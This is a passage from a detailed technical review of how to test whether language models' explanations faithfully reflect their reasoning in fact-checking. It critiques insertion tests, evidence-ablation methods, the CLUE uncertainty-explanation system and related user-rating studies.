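Which style is better depends on how often insertions change the verdict, and that depends mostly on the words the tester chose. Correlational scores from different sets of insertions are therefore hard to compare.

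To avoid this problem, the researchers treated the explanation as a detector of influential words. They asked each model for explanations of five lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and recorded how often it mentioned influential and harmless words at each length. From these points they calculated F-AUROC, which is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information and 1 if they identify the influential words perfectly. F-AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the influential words are. It also doesn't need token probabilities, so the researchers could apply it to Claude, GPT and Gemini models too.

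The trend with size is encouraging, but it may not hold when a model's real reason is one people would reject. On simple common-sense tasks, an accurate model probably relies on the same facts as a person would. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that it could then score well just by giving the explanation a person would find plausible, without describing its own decision process. But if a fact-checking model trusts any passage attributed to a university, the plausible explanation differs from the true one.

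### Asking the model to revise its explanation

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested whether models can improve their own explanations. A model answered a question, explained its answer and rewrote the explanation up to three times. Before each rewrite, it received either its own written criticism of the explanation or a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. The lists came from the model's attention weights, a gradient-based method or the model's own response when asked which words mattered.

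The experiments used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. On average, the original explanations left out the inserted word in 54.8% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Written criticism reduced this to 47.6%, word lists based on attention to 36.0%, and word lists the models wrote themselves to 37.2%.

Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because the feedback listed important words and the test then searched the explanation for one particular word. Inputs are usually a sentence or two long, so a list of five words has a fair chance of including the inserted one. The explanations also became longer with each round. Length can't explain the whole result, since written criticism produced the longest explanations but the smaller improvement. But Wang and Atanasova didn't report how often the revised explanations mentioned harmless insertions,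 so it is unclear whether the explanations became more selective or just repeated more of the input.

### Removing evidence from fact-checks

None of these experiments used fact-checking data. The closest task is natural language inference, in which the premise serves as the evidence and the hypothesis as the claim. But the premise is usually a caption-like sentence about an unnamed person, so the model can't answer from facts it learned in training. In fact-checking, the model may have seen the claim in training, and it often has to weigh several conflicting passages. The rates above are therefore weak evidence of how often fact-checking explanations are unfaithful.

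The tests that do use fact-checking data mostly remove evidence instead of inserting words. In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) used four datasets: SciFact, AVeriTeC, FEVEROUS and FM2. FEVEROUS extends FEVER with evidence from tables as well as text, and FM2's claims come from an online game in which players write claims that are hard for other players to check. The researchers mixed the evidence that annotators had marked as useful with irrelevant passages, then ran each model many times on the same claim with different subsets of the evidence.

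One of their two methods, SHAP, estimates how much each passage adds to the probability of a verdict, averaged over the possible orders in which someone could add the passages. Suppose a model gives "refuted" these probabilities for the bridge claim:

| Passages supplied | Probability of "refuted" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Press release | 0.10 |
| Survey | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.70 |

The survey adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.50. The press release adds −0.30 if it comes first and −0.10 if it comes second, which averages to −0.20. With the baseline of 0.40, these contributions add up to the final 0.70. Averaging over orders also helps when two passages contain the same information. Deleting either one might change nothing, because the other remains, but SHAP would still assign credit to both.

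The second method, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the model's answers on random subsets of the passages. Both methods leave a baseline that the passages don't explain. This baseline can reflect the wording of the claim, the model's knowledge or a bias toward one verdict, and the researchers caution against treating it as the effect of the claim alone.

The models differed in how much they used the evidence. RoBERTa, a small model the researchers had trained for the task, relied mainly on useful evidence when it called a FEVEROUS claim refuted, but the baseline dominated when it called a claim supported. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that the model may have answered "supported" whenever it found nothing to refute the claim. On AVeriTeC, the baseline dominated for every verdict. An explanation that credited those verdicts to a particular passage would probably be misleading, even if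 the passage agreed with the verdict.

Llama 3.1 70B seemed to rely more on the evidence and to draw on more passages. But because it was expensive to run, the researchers tested only 100 subsets per claim, compared with 500 for the smaller models, and they treat its results as qualitative. They didn't remove evidence for GPT-4.1 mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two models identified passages as useful, and their choices matched the annotators' well, but this doesn't show whether those passages decided the models' verdicts.

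*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) gives a more direct warning, describing verdicts that stay the same after the supporting evidence is removed. It proposes training models on altered examples so that their verdicts depend on the evidence they receive. The unchanged verdicts fit GPT-5's results on the false health claims, most of which the model rejected without seeing the study.

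These experiments test which evidence a verdict depends on, but they don't score free-text explanations. A tester could do both by removing each passage in turn and checking whether the explanation gives the most weight to the passages whose removal changed the verdict most.

### Odd words and altered passages

Inserted words are often strange, so Siegel and colleagues had a language model rank the edited sentences by how natural they were. They kept the top 20% in their 2024 study, but only the top 5% in their 2025 study because they found that many of the top 20% were still highly unnatural. A model may react to an odd word because it makes the sentence confusing, and the model may not behave that way on ordinary claims. Still, if the odd word changed the verdict, a faithful explanation should reflect that.

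Edits that change the facts in a passage can go wrong too. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), people checked 100 evidence passages that the researchers had altered with help from GPT-4o. They found that 95% were still relevant to the claim, but only 88% fitted the verdict they were meant to support. If a model's verdict did not follow one of the other 12%, the edit might be at fault.

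*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues more broadly that masking tests are unsuitable for large language models. A model may ignore the input and answer from memory, in which case masking parts of the input has no effect. But the paper concedes that an explanation may be unfaithful if it credits part of the input and masking that part changes nothing. The second point seems more important for fact-checking, because users need to know whether a verdict came from the cited sources or from memory.

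### When a mention isn't a reason

The insertion tests also treat mentioning a word as giving it as a reason. "The survey was preliminary, but that is irrelevant" would pass a simple text search, even though it denies the word's influence. "The survey's results may still change" would fail, although it expresses the same idea as "preliminary". In a manual check of 800 instances, Atanasova and colleagues found no paraphrases of the inserted words, but their models were small and trained to imitate short human explanations. For the 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions by meaning, and found that this might introduce other errors.

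The insertion tests also miss redundant reasons. If the evidence already contains a sufficient reason for "refuted", adding a second one will barely change the probabilities, even if the model relies on both.

Another way to avoid searching for a word is to have the model propose the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models what change to the input would alter their prediction, then makes that change and checks whether the prediction changes. In the bridge example, a model might answer that it would have returned "supported" if the later survey had found 20 minutes. The tester can then edit the figure and check the new verdict. The study also scores how small the edit is, because a model could otherwise pass by rewriting the whole passage, and how much the edit overlaps with the words that people marked as important.

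### Self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank object that these tests measure only self-consistency, and their objection applies even if the edit and the reading of the explanation are perfect. A model might use one internal process to choose the verdict and another to write the explanation. If both respond to the inserted word in similar ways, the explanation will pass the test even though it doesn't describe how the model reached the verdict.

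They also compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave widely different results for the same models and data. They couldn't establish whether self-consistency was related to model size. The later study of 75 models covered far more sizes and found a clear trend with size, but it used only one family of tests.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributes to the verdict and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It doesn't require edited sentences. In the bridge example, a low score could mean that "university" strongly affected the verdict but hardly affected the explanation. CC-SHAP is closer to the model's workings than a word search, but Parcalabescu and Frank still call it a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because two different processes can depend on the same words.

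The Correlational Counterfactual Test may be open to the same criticism, even though it uses the model's probabilities as well as its text. The phi-CCT, which doesn't use the probabilities, accounted for 92% of the variation in the original score across models and prompts, so they added little.

### Testing the tests

Researchers can't easily check a faithfulness test, because they rarely know a model's real reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, addressed this by giving models different reasons for the same answer. They altered one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

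A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs on which it does so its diagnosticity, and a test that scored explanations at random would reach 0.5. They included several tests for reasoning that a model writes before its answer:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning short.
- Filler tokens replace the reasoning with dots.
- Adding mistakes inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
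- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning and lets the model write the rest.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, the first three changes should affect it and the fourth should not. These were the results on the fact-checking task:

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 |
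| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 |

The zeros for the counterfactual test are less damning than they look because they come largely from the scoring. A test gets credit only if it scores the faithful explanation strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure, and a test that only passes or fails an explanation produces many ties. The researchers also wrote both explanations in advance, so neither was likely to contain a randomly inserted word and the two would nearly always get the same result.

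The other tests show the effect of ties clearly. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the filler-token test to pass or fail, its score for Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008. They didn't include the Correlational Counterfactual Test. It might have done better than the original because it produces a graded score, although it applies to a set of explanations rather than a single one.

The differences between the two models are harder to dismiss. The filler-token test usually picked the right explanation for Qwen and the wrong one for Gemma. No test beat chance for both models on all four tasks in the study. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, significantly beating chance in five of eight comparisons. The fact-checking task was also very simple, with yes-or-no questions about single facts and no passages to read, so a test that did well on it could still fail on conflicting evidence.

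*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two other faithfulness measures on inference, common-sense, logic and mathematics problems. The first, fm1, averages three scores, including one for whether the model detects when important words are missing from the input. The second, fm2 (unrelated to the FM2 dataset), edits an explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model then gives that answer. In roughly half of cases, the two measures disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful.

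That figure overstates how much the two measures disagree. The researchers counted only the top quarter of explanations on the first measure as faithful. If three quarters of all explanations counted as faithful on the second, the measures would disagree on at least half of them even if both ranked every explanation in the same order. The disagreement still matters to anyone who reports a single percentage of faithful explanations, because that percentage can depend heavily on the cutoff.

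Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a stronger comparison in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis. They trained models to do better on one test, then checked whether the models also improved on others. Their method, FaithMATE, has a model write several chains of reasoning for each question, scores them on the chosen test and trains the model to prefer the best ones. If the tests measured the same property, training on one should improve results on the rest.

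Training a model on one of the four reasoning tests above often didn't improve its score on another. The researchers used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. The score on the other test improved in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If training had moved the other scores up or down at random, about 36 of each 72 would have improved. The tests therefore seem to overlap in what they measure, but a gain on one is poor evidence of a gain on another.

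In another of the study's tests, researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Training on this test improved the scores on the others more consistently, in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. It comes closest to what Parcalabescu and Frank ask for, since it intervenes inside the model. But it can only remove knowledge that appears in the model's written reasoning. If the word "university" led a model to favor the later survey but its reasoning never mentioned the word, there would be no step to unlearn.

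## An experiment on explanations of uncertainty

Sun and colleagues adapted the insertion test to fact-checking, using claims from HealthVer and DRUID with two passages of evidence for each. Their system, CLUE (Conflict- and Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations), has a model explain why it is unsure of its verdict. For the Alder bridge claim, an uncertainty explanation would describe the conflict between the council's 20 minutes and the survey's 34, while an ordinary explanation would justify "refuted".

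Fact-checkers have asked for something close to this. Sun and colleagues published the final version of the paper in July 2026. It tests CLUE with a measure based on predictive entropy, two measures of how closely explanations follow their prompt, and an inference model.

### From entropy to an explanation

CLUE works in four steps:

1. The model reads the claim and both passages, and CLUE calculates the predictive entropy of its three verdict probabilities.
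2. CLUE looks for pairs of spans (short stretches of text) that the model links most strongly across the claim and the passages.
3. GPT-4o labels the two spans in each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The model receives the three most important pairs with their labels, returns a verdict and explains how the pairs affect its confidence.

The second step uses attention heads, components of a language model that weight each pair of tokens (words or parts of words) by how much one draws on the other. CLUE takes the head in the model's last layer that matters most to the verdict and treats its weights as a network. A clustering algorithm then groups the tokens into spans. For the bridge, the pairs of spans might be "halved" and "20 minutes" (agree), "halved" and "34 minutes" (disagree), and "20 minutes" and "34 minutes" (disagree).

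Sun and colleagues tested two versions. CLUE-Span follows the four steps unchanged, while CLUE-Span+Steering also alters the model's attention as it writes. In 100 heads, steering multiplies the weight of every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01, then rescales all the weights. If a head gives the spans 10% of its attention, steering raises their share to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.009), or about 92%. To choose the 100 heads, the researchers switched off each head in turn on 300 examples and measured how much the entropy changed.

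The baseline prompt required the model to find the three most influential pairs itself and explain how they affected its confidence. Both prompts contained three worked examples, so the main difference was that the baseline omitted the list of spans and labels. The comparison can't show that the spans selected using attention were the right ones, because randomly chosen spans might also have made the explanations more concrete.

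GPT-4o's labels raise another concern, because they put a second model's reading of the evidence into the prompt. A faithful explanation should describe how the first model read the passages, even if it misread them. One of the paper's appendices partly addresses this by showing that most of Qwen2.5 14B's faithfulness score with steering doesn't depend on GPT-4o. When Qwen labelled the pairs for its own explanations, the score fell from 0.102 to 0.076 on DRUID and from 0.033 to 0.025 on HealthVer.

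### Twelve insertions per item

The researchers took 600 items from each dataset and tested three open models, Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Gemma 2 9B. In each item they picked four nouns or verbs at random and tried three random adjectives or adverbs before each, one at a time. This gave 12 altered inputs per item, or 7,200 per dataset. Siegel and colleagues filtered out unnatural sentences, but Sun and colleagues don't describe doing so.

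Their faithfulness measure, Entropy-CCT, follows the Correlational Counterfactual Test but replaces the total variation distance with the absolute change in entropy. It asks whether explanations mention the inserted words that changed the model's uncertainty more often than the words that didn't:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(n₁ × n₀ / n²)

M₁ is the average change in entropy for the inserted words that the explanation mentions, and M₀ is the average for those it leaves out. The two groups contain n₁ and n₀ words, n is their total, and s is the standard deviation of all the entropy changes.

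Suppose the explanations mention three of the 12 words inserted into the bridge item. Those three changed the entropy by 0.12 on average and the other nine by 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The first part of the formula is 0.04 / 0.10, or 0.4, and the second is the square root of 27/144, or about 0.43. The score is their product, about 0.17. The published scores pool all 7,200 insertions instead of averaging over items.

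### Faithfulness scores

The table gives Entropy-CCT and label-explanation entailment, the share of explanations that entail the model's own verdict.

| Model and method | Entropy-CCT, HealthVer | Entropy-CCT, DRUID | Entailment, HealthVer | Entailment, DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, baseline | −0.028 | −0.080 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, CLUE-Span | 0.006 | 0.089 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen, with steering | 0.033 | 0.102 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
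| OLMo, baseline | −0.100 | −0.130 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| OLMo, CLUE-Span | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| OLMo, with steering | 0.020 | 0.099 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, baseline | −0.105 | −0.120 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, CLUE-Span | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, with steering | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

All six baseline scores are negative, so those explanations tended to mention the inserted words that had less effect on the model's uncertainty. CLUE-Span raised every score to zero or slightly above, and steering raised each one further. The steered scores are close to 0.10 for all three models on DRUID but only between 0.020 and 0.033 on HealthVer, so even the best HealthVer explanations gave almost no indication of which inserted words had mattered.

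Differences in explanation length probably don't explain the gap between CLUE and the baseline, although short explanations can score better on correlation. Qwen took about 15 seconds per explanation on HealthVer with each of the three methods, which suggests that the explanations were similar in length.

It is less clear why supplying spans helps. If CLUE extracted new spans after each insertion, an influential inserted word could enter the list that the model is told to discuss. But Sun and colleagues may have reused the original spans for most altered inputs. They spent about $30 on GPT-4o's labels at roughly $0.003 per instance, enough for about 10,000 instances, whereas the three models and two datasets involve 43,200 altered inputs. If they did reuse spans, some of the gain might come from inserted words that landed next to a listed noun. For example, "preliminary", inserted before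 "survey", could change the model's probabilities and also enter the explanation along with the noun.

### Span coverage and span extraneousness

Two further measures check whether the explanation follows the list of spans:

span coverage = supplied pairs that the explanation mentions / all supplied pairs
span extraneousness = mentioned pairs that were not on the list / all mentioned pairs

If an explanation mentions two of the three supplied pairs and one that was not supplied, its coverage is 2/3 and its extraneousness is 1/3. High coverage and low extraneousness are better.

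The models followed the list loosely. Coverage ranged from 0.08, for OLMo on DRUID without steering, to 0.44, for Qwen on HealthVer with steering. Even at the highest coverage, an explanation mentioned only about 1.3 of the three pairs on average. Extraneousness ranged from 0.20 to 0.83. Steering raised coverage in all six comparisons and lowered extraneousness in five. In the sixth, Gemma on DRUID, extraneousness rose from 0.43 to 0.47.

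These figures measure how well a model follows its prompt. They are evidence of faithfulness only if the listed spans are the source of the model's uncertainty. CLUE extracts those spans from the head that matters most to the verdict, which may not be the head that matters most to the entropy. The researchers left the baseline out of these measures because its prompt contained no list. Scoring it would still have been useful, since that prompt asked the model to name its three most influential pairs. A large overlap with the extracted pairs would have been some evidence that the two methods were finding the same thing.

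### Changes that entropy misses

Entropy stays the same when two verdicts swap probabilities. The invented examples below compare the change in entropy with the total variation distance, which the original test used. Each set lists the probabilities of "refuted", "not enough information" and "supported", in that order.

| Before the insertion | After the insertion | Change in entropy | Distance |
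|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 / 0 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the inserted word reverses the verdict, yet Entropy-CCT counts it as having no effect. An explanation that mentions the word loses credit for it. CLUE explains uncertainty, and the model is exactly as uncertain as before, but the reasons for its uncertainty can't be the same. Evidence that counted in favour of the leading verdict before the insertion may count against it afterwards.

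The second row is harder to defend. At first the model is uncertain between "refuted" and "supported", as it might be when two passages conflict. After the insertion it is uncertain between "refuted" and "not enough information". CLUE is supposed to explain the source of the uncertainty, but the measure doesn't detect that the source has changed.

Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the change. A word that makes the model more certain counts the same as one that makes it less certain, so an explanation could give the wrong direction for the effect and still pass. Sun and colleagues could have calculated the distance from the probabilities in the same runs, and reporting both scores would have shown how often such cases arise.

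The random insertions also test CLUE's explanations only indirectly, because the explanations are about agreement and conflict between passages, and an extra adverb rarely creates or removes a conflict. A more direct test would replace the university survey with one that confirms the council's figures. The entropy should then change, and a faithful explanation should no longer mention a disagreement.

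### Correlations of about 0.1

A correlation of 0.102 means that whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in entropy changes. Siegel and colleagues obtained scores between 0.036 and 0.411 for the Llama 2 models on the original test. CLUE's best results are in the lower part of that range, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and the measure of impact differ.

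Sun and colleagues present the scores as percentage points, with each 0.01 adding about one point to the chance that an explanation names an influential word. An appendix adds that the groups must be roughly balanced. If half of the insertions are influential and the explanations mention half of all inserted words, a score of 0.10 means that they mention 55% of the influential words and 45% of the others, a gap of ten points. Qwen's gain of 0.18 over the baseline on DRUID, which the researchers describe as 18 points, would then raise the mention rate for influential words by only nine points and lower the rate for the others by nine.

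Without balance, the same score can correspond to quite different gaps.

| Insertions that are influential | Inserted words mentioned | Gap at a score of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 points (55% against 45%) |
| 50% | 10% | 6 points (13% against 7%) |
| 10% | 50% | 17 points (65% against 48%) |

The paper doesn't report how often the explanations mentioned inserted words, so readers can't tell which row is closest.

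### Insertions grouped by item

The researchers tested whether each score differed from zero with a standard t-test:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

With n = 7,200, a score of 0.102 gives a t of 8.70, far above the 2.58 needed for significance at the 1% level. Four of the six steered scores passed this threshold: all three on DRUID and Qwen's on HealthVer.

This test treats the 7,200 insertions as independent, but they come in groups of 12 that share a claim and two passages. If a model's verdict on one claim is finely balanced, most of the 12 insertions may change its entropy. In their study of 75 models, Siegel and colleagues accounted for such grouping by resampling whole items instead of single insertions when they calculated margins of error.

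In the extreme case, where the 12 insertions in an item carried no more information than one, n would be 600. Qwen's t on HealthVer would then fall from 2.80 to 0.81, far from significant. The three steered DRUID scores would have t values of 2.4 to 2.5, still significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The positive result on DRUID therefore looks real, but the one on HealthVer may be due to chance.

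Each t-test also compares a score with zero, but the main claim is that CLUE beats the baseline. Under the same extreme assumption, the typical error in the gap between two scores would be about 0.06. On DRUID, steering scored 0.18 to 0.23 higher than the baseline, at least three times that error. On HealthVer, the gains were 0.12 for OLMo, 0.13 for Gemma and only 0.06 for Qwen.

Pooling can also produce a correlation unrelated to how well explanations pick out influential words. For example, every insertion might change the entropy by 0.02 in one item and by 0.20 in another. If the first item's explanations quote the evidence at length and mention 10 of 12 words, while the second's are brief and mention two of 12, the pooled correlation is −0.67, even though all the words within each item matter equally. A similar effect might explain the negative baseline scores, which are otherwise puzzling.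 Calculating the correlation within each item would remove the problem, but resampling items wouldn't.

### Predicted labels and gold labels

The statistical evidence is stronger for CLUE's gains in label-explanation entailment. Gemma's score on DRUID rose from 0.57 to 0.81 with steering, and the margin of error for 600 items is at most four percentage points. Qwen's gain on HealthVer with CLUE-Span, from 0.74 to 0.75, is less clear.

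The entailment score compares each explanation with the model's own verdict. In their introduction, Sun and colleagues write that CLUE's explanations agree more closely with "the gold fact-checking labels" than the baseline's do, but none of their automatic measures uses those labels. The paper also doesn't report how often the models' verdicts were correct. Sun describes the result more accurately in her thesis, where she calls the explanations "better aligned with the predicted verdict".

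The difference could be large. Suppose a model gives the right verdict on 60 of 100 claims, and 81 of its explanations entail its own verdict. If those 81 include all 40 explanations of wrong verdicts, only 41 explanations entail the gold label. If they include all 60 explanations of right verdicts, the remaining 19 explanations could also entail the gold label, for a total of 79. In this example, an entailment score of 0.81 is compatible with 41% to 79% of explanations entailing the gold label.

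Entailment is also an awkward standard for explanations of uncertainty. "The council's figures support the claim but the later survey contradicts them, so the verdict is uncertain" is a good account of why a model might be uncertain about the bridge claim, but it doesn't entail that the evidence refutes the claim, and an inference model would probably label it neutral. "The later survey found 34 minutes, so the evidence refutes the claim" would pass easily, although it leaves out the conflict. A very high score could therefore mean that the explanations understate the uncertainty they are meant to describe.

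### Clipped spans and wrong labels

The researchers checked 150 extracted pairs by hand, three from each of 50 HealthVer items. In 35 pairs, at least one span was incomplete or too vague to mean much, such as "is not", or "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 129 of the 150 pairs (86%) correctly. In 12 of its 21 mistakes, it labelled an agreeing pair as unrelated, typically because one span was incomplete.

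Thirteen of the 21 mislabelled pairs then appeared in Qwen's explanations. An explanation can therefore follow its list of spans closely, which improves its coverage, and still misdescribe how the passages relate. Sun and colleagues also report that the items with wrong labels had an average Entropy-CCT of 0.020, compared with 0.033 for all of HealthVer, and suggest that labelling errors may make explanations less faithful. This comparison is almost no evidence for that, because the 21 mistakes cover at most 21 items, or 252 insertions, and a correlation based on so few typically varies by about 0.06 by chance.

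CLUE can point only to text in the claim and the passages, so even perfect spans would leave some uncertainty unexplained. If a model is uncertain because the survey contradicts something it learned in training, no pair of spans contains the cause. The researchers acknowledge that CLUE can't explain this kind of uncertainty, or uncertainty that comes from insufficient evidence or gaps in the model's knowledge. Sun proposes in the thesis that future explanations should also indicate whether the model's stored knowledge contributed to its answer.

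### A third passage and a reasoning model

Two more experiments on HealthVer tested whether the results hold under other conditions. One gave Qwen three passages per claim instead of two and supplied six pairs of spans. The other kept two passages but used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. The Entropy-CCT scores were as follows.

| Set-up | Baseline | CLUE-Span | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
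| Qwen2.5 14B, two passages | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, three passages | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, two passages | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The three methods ranked in the same order each time, which supports CLUE. But the set-up affected the scores more than the method did. Adding a third passage raised the baseline by about 0.11, whereas steering added 0.05 or 0.06 to the baseline in each set-up. The reasoning model's baseline of 0.12 was higher than any of CLUE's scores in the main experiment.

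Sun and colleagues suggest that richer evidence lets explanations capture more of the relations between passages, and that the reasoning model's thinking step may make its explanations more faithful. Neither experiment tests these ideas. The reasoning model covered up to 67% of the supplied pairs, but 59% to 64% of the pairs it mentioned were not on the list, a higher share than for Qwen with steering. CLUE had little room to improve the model's label-explanation entailment, which was 0.88 with the baseline prompt and 0.89 or 0.90 with CLUE.

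A reasoning model's entropy depends on when the software reads the probabilities, which the paper doesn't specify. Probabilities read before the model reasons reflect a first guess that may change during reasoning. Afterwards, there may be very little uncertainty left to explain, as with GPT-4.1-mini's near-certain verdicts. The reasoning model's 0.18 and Qwen's 0.033 may therefore not measure the same kind of uncertainty.

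## Ratings and user studies with people

Researchers study readers' reactions to explanations in two main ways. A rating study measures plausibility by having people score or rank explanations for qualities such as helpfulness. In a decision study, people use an explanation to make a choice, and researchers count how often the choice is a good one. The results can differ because readers might give high marks to an explanation that leads them to accept a wrong verdict.

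### Rankings of CLUE's explanations

Sun and colleagues also ran a rating study of CLUE. They recruited 12 native English speakers online and chose 40 claims, half from DRUID and half from HealthVer. Qwen2.5 14B wrote three explanations for each claim, one with the baseline prompt and one with each version of CLUE, making 120 in total. Each participant read ten claims with their evidence, verdicts and certainty scores, and ranked the three explanations on five criteria:

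- helpfulness for checking the claim
- coverage of the important information
- non-redundancy
- logical consistency with the claim and evidence
- overall quality

The task took about 20 minutes and included two extra items to check attention. For each claim, participants therefore had less than two minutes to read the claim, two passages and three explanations, and to rank the explanations five times.

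Sun and colleagues report that participants ranked CLUE's explanations first 67% to 78% of the time, and the baseline's 24% to 34%. These shares add up to about 100%, so the CLUE figure appears to combine both versions. A participant choosing at random would put one of the two CLUE explanations first 67% of the time. The table compares the first-place shares with the mean ranks from the paper's appendix (lower ranks are better).

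| Criterion | Either CLUE version first | Baseline, mean rank | CLUE-Span, mean rank | With steering, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73% | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | 72% | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Non-redundancy | 76% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Consistency | 72% | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality | 68% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

Both versions of CLUE had a better mean rank than the baseline on every criterion, but the gaps are small. With 120 rankings, chance typically shifts a first-place share by about 4 percentage points and the gap between two mean ranks by about 0.13. Only the 76% share for non-redundancy differs from chance by more than twice those amounts, and none of the gaps in mean rank do. The rankings also came from only 12 people, so the real uncertainty is larger. At most, the study supports a slight preference for CLUE on coverage and redundancy, and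 it shows almost no preference on overall quality.

The participants also disagreed with one another. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking, and describe the results as moderate to low. They calculated W for each criterion in four groups of claims, which gave 20 values. Two are 0.44 and 0.49, and the other 18 are below 0.16. Random rankings give an average W of 1 divided by the number of rankings, which would be 0.03 if each group pooled 30 rankings. Thirteen of the values are below that.

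### Faithfulness and plausibility

Sun and colleagues report a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. CLUE with steering had the highest faithfulness scores, but people ranked CLUE-Span slightly higher on overall quality. The researchers suggest that steering makes the text less natural to read because it keeps the wording close to the extracted spans, some of which are fragments.

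The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a difference of 0.017 in mean rank, or a total of two places across 120 rankings. People ranked the steered explanations higher on helpfulness, coverage and non-redundancy. In her thesis, Sun calls the unsteered version more helpful, which contradicts the mean ranks.

On DRUID, people ranked the steered explanations above CLUE-Span's on all five criteria, so the more faithful version was also the more plausible. But on HealthVer, they ranked the steered explanations lower on all five.

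The human rankings also differ from the automatic scores when CLUE-Span is compared with the baseline. On DRUID, CLUE-Span clearly improved Qwen's scores for faithfulness and label-explanation entailment, but its mean ranks stayed within 0.04 of the baseline's. On HealthVer, the automatic scores barely rose, yet people ranked CLUE-Span higher by 0.12 to 0.37 on average. With 60 rankings per dataset, chance could explain this mismatch. Participants also had little basis for judging faithfulness, since they never saw how the model responded to a changed input.

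### Helpfulness ratings from Community Notes

Much larger sets of ratings exist for explanations written by people. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) collected 104,966 posts from X with their Community Notes. X's algorithm combines volunteers' ratings to classify each note as helpful or unhelpful, and the dataset records the raters' reasons in 18 categories. About 64% of the posts had only helpful notes and 31% had only unhelpful ones. The dataset omits notes without enough ratings for a clear result, which are probably most of the notes on the platform.

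Models predicted the helpfulness label well, with F1 scores of up to 0.93, but none scored above 0.70 on the reasons. The 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "helpful" would score about 0.80 if two thirds of the notes are helpful and the F1 refers to that label.

The models read only the post and the note, without any evidence, so they could predict most of the ratings without checking whether a note was true, perhaps from its tone or the subject of the post. Predicted helpfulness is therefore a poor substitute for a groundedness check. A low rating also may not reflect the quality of the explanation, since one common reason was that the post didn't need a note.

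Xing and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B the predicted helpfulness of each piece of evidence as it checked climate claims. Its score rose from 0.517 to at most 0.535.

### Decisions with and without explanations

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people decide when to rely on a model. They divided 208 crowd workers into three groups. One group saw uncertainty explanations made with CLUE, another saw ordinary explanations of the verdict, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the model's certainty.

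All participants judged the same eight DRUID claims, such as "A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas" and "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics." Qwen2.5 14B had judged four of the claims correctly and four incorrectly, and two verdicts in each group of four had a certainty above 50%. Participants could click to reveal two evidence passages and had five minutes per claim.

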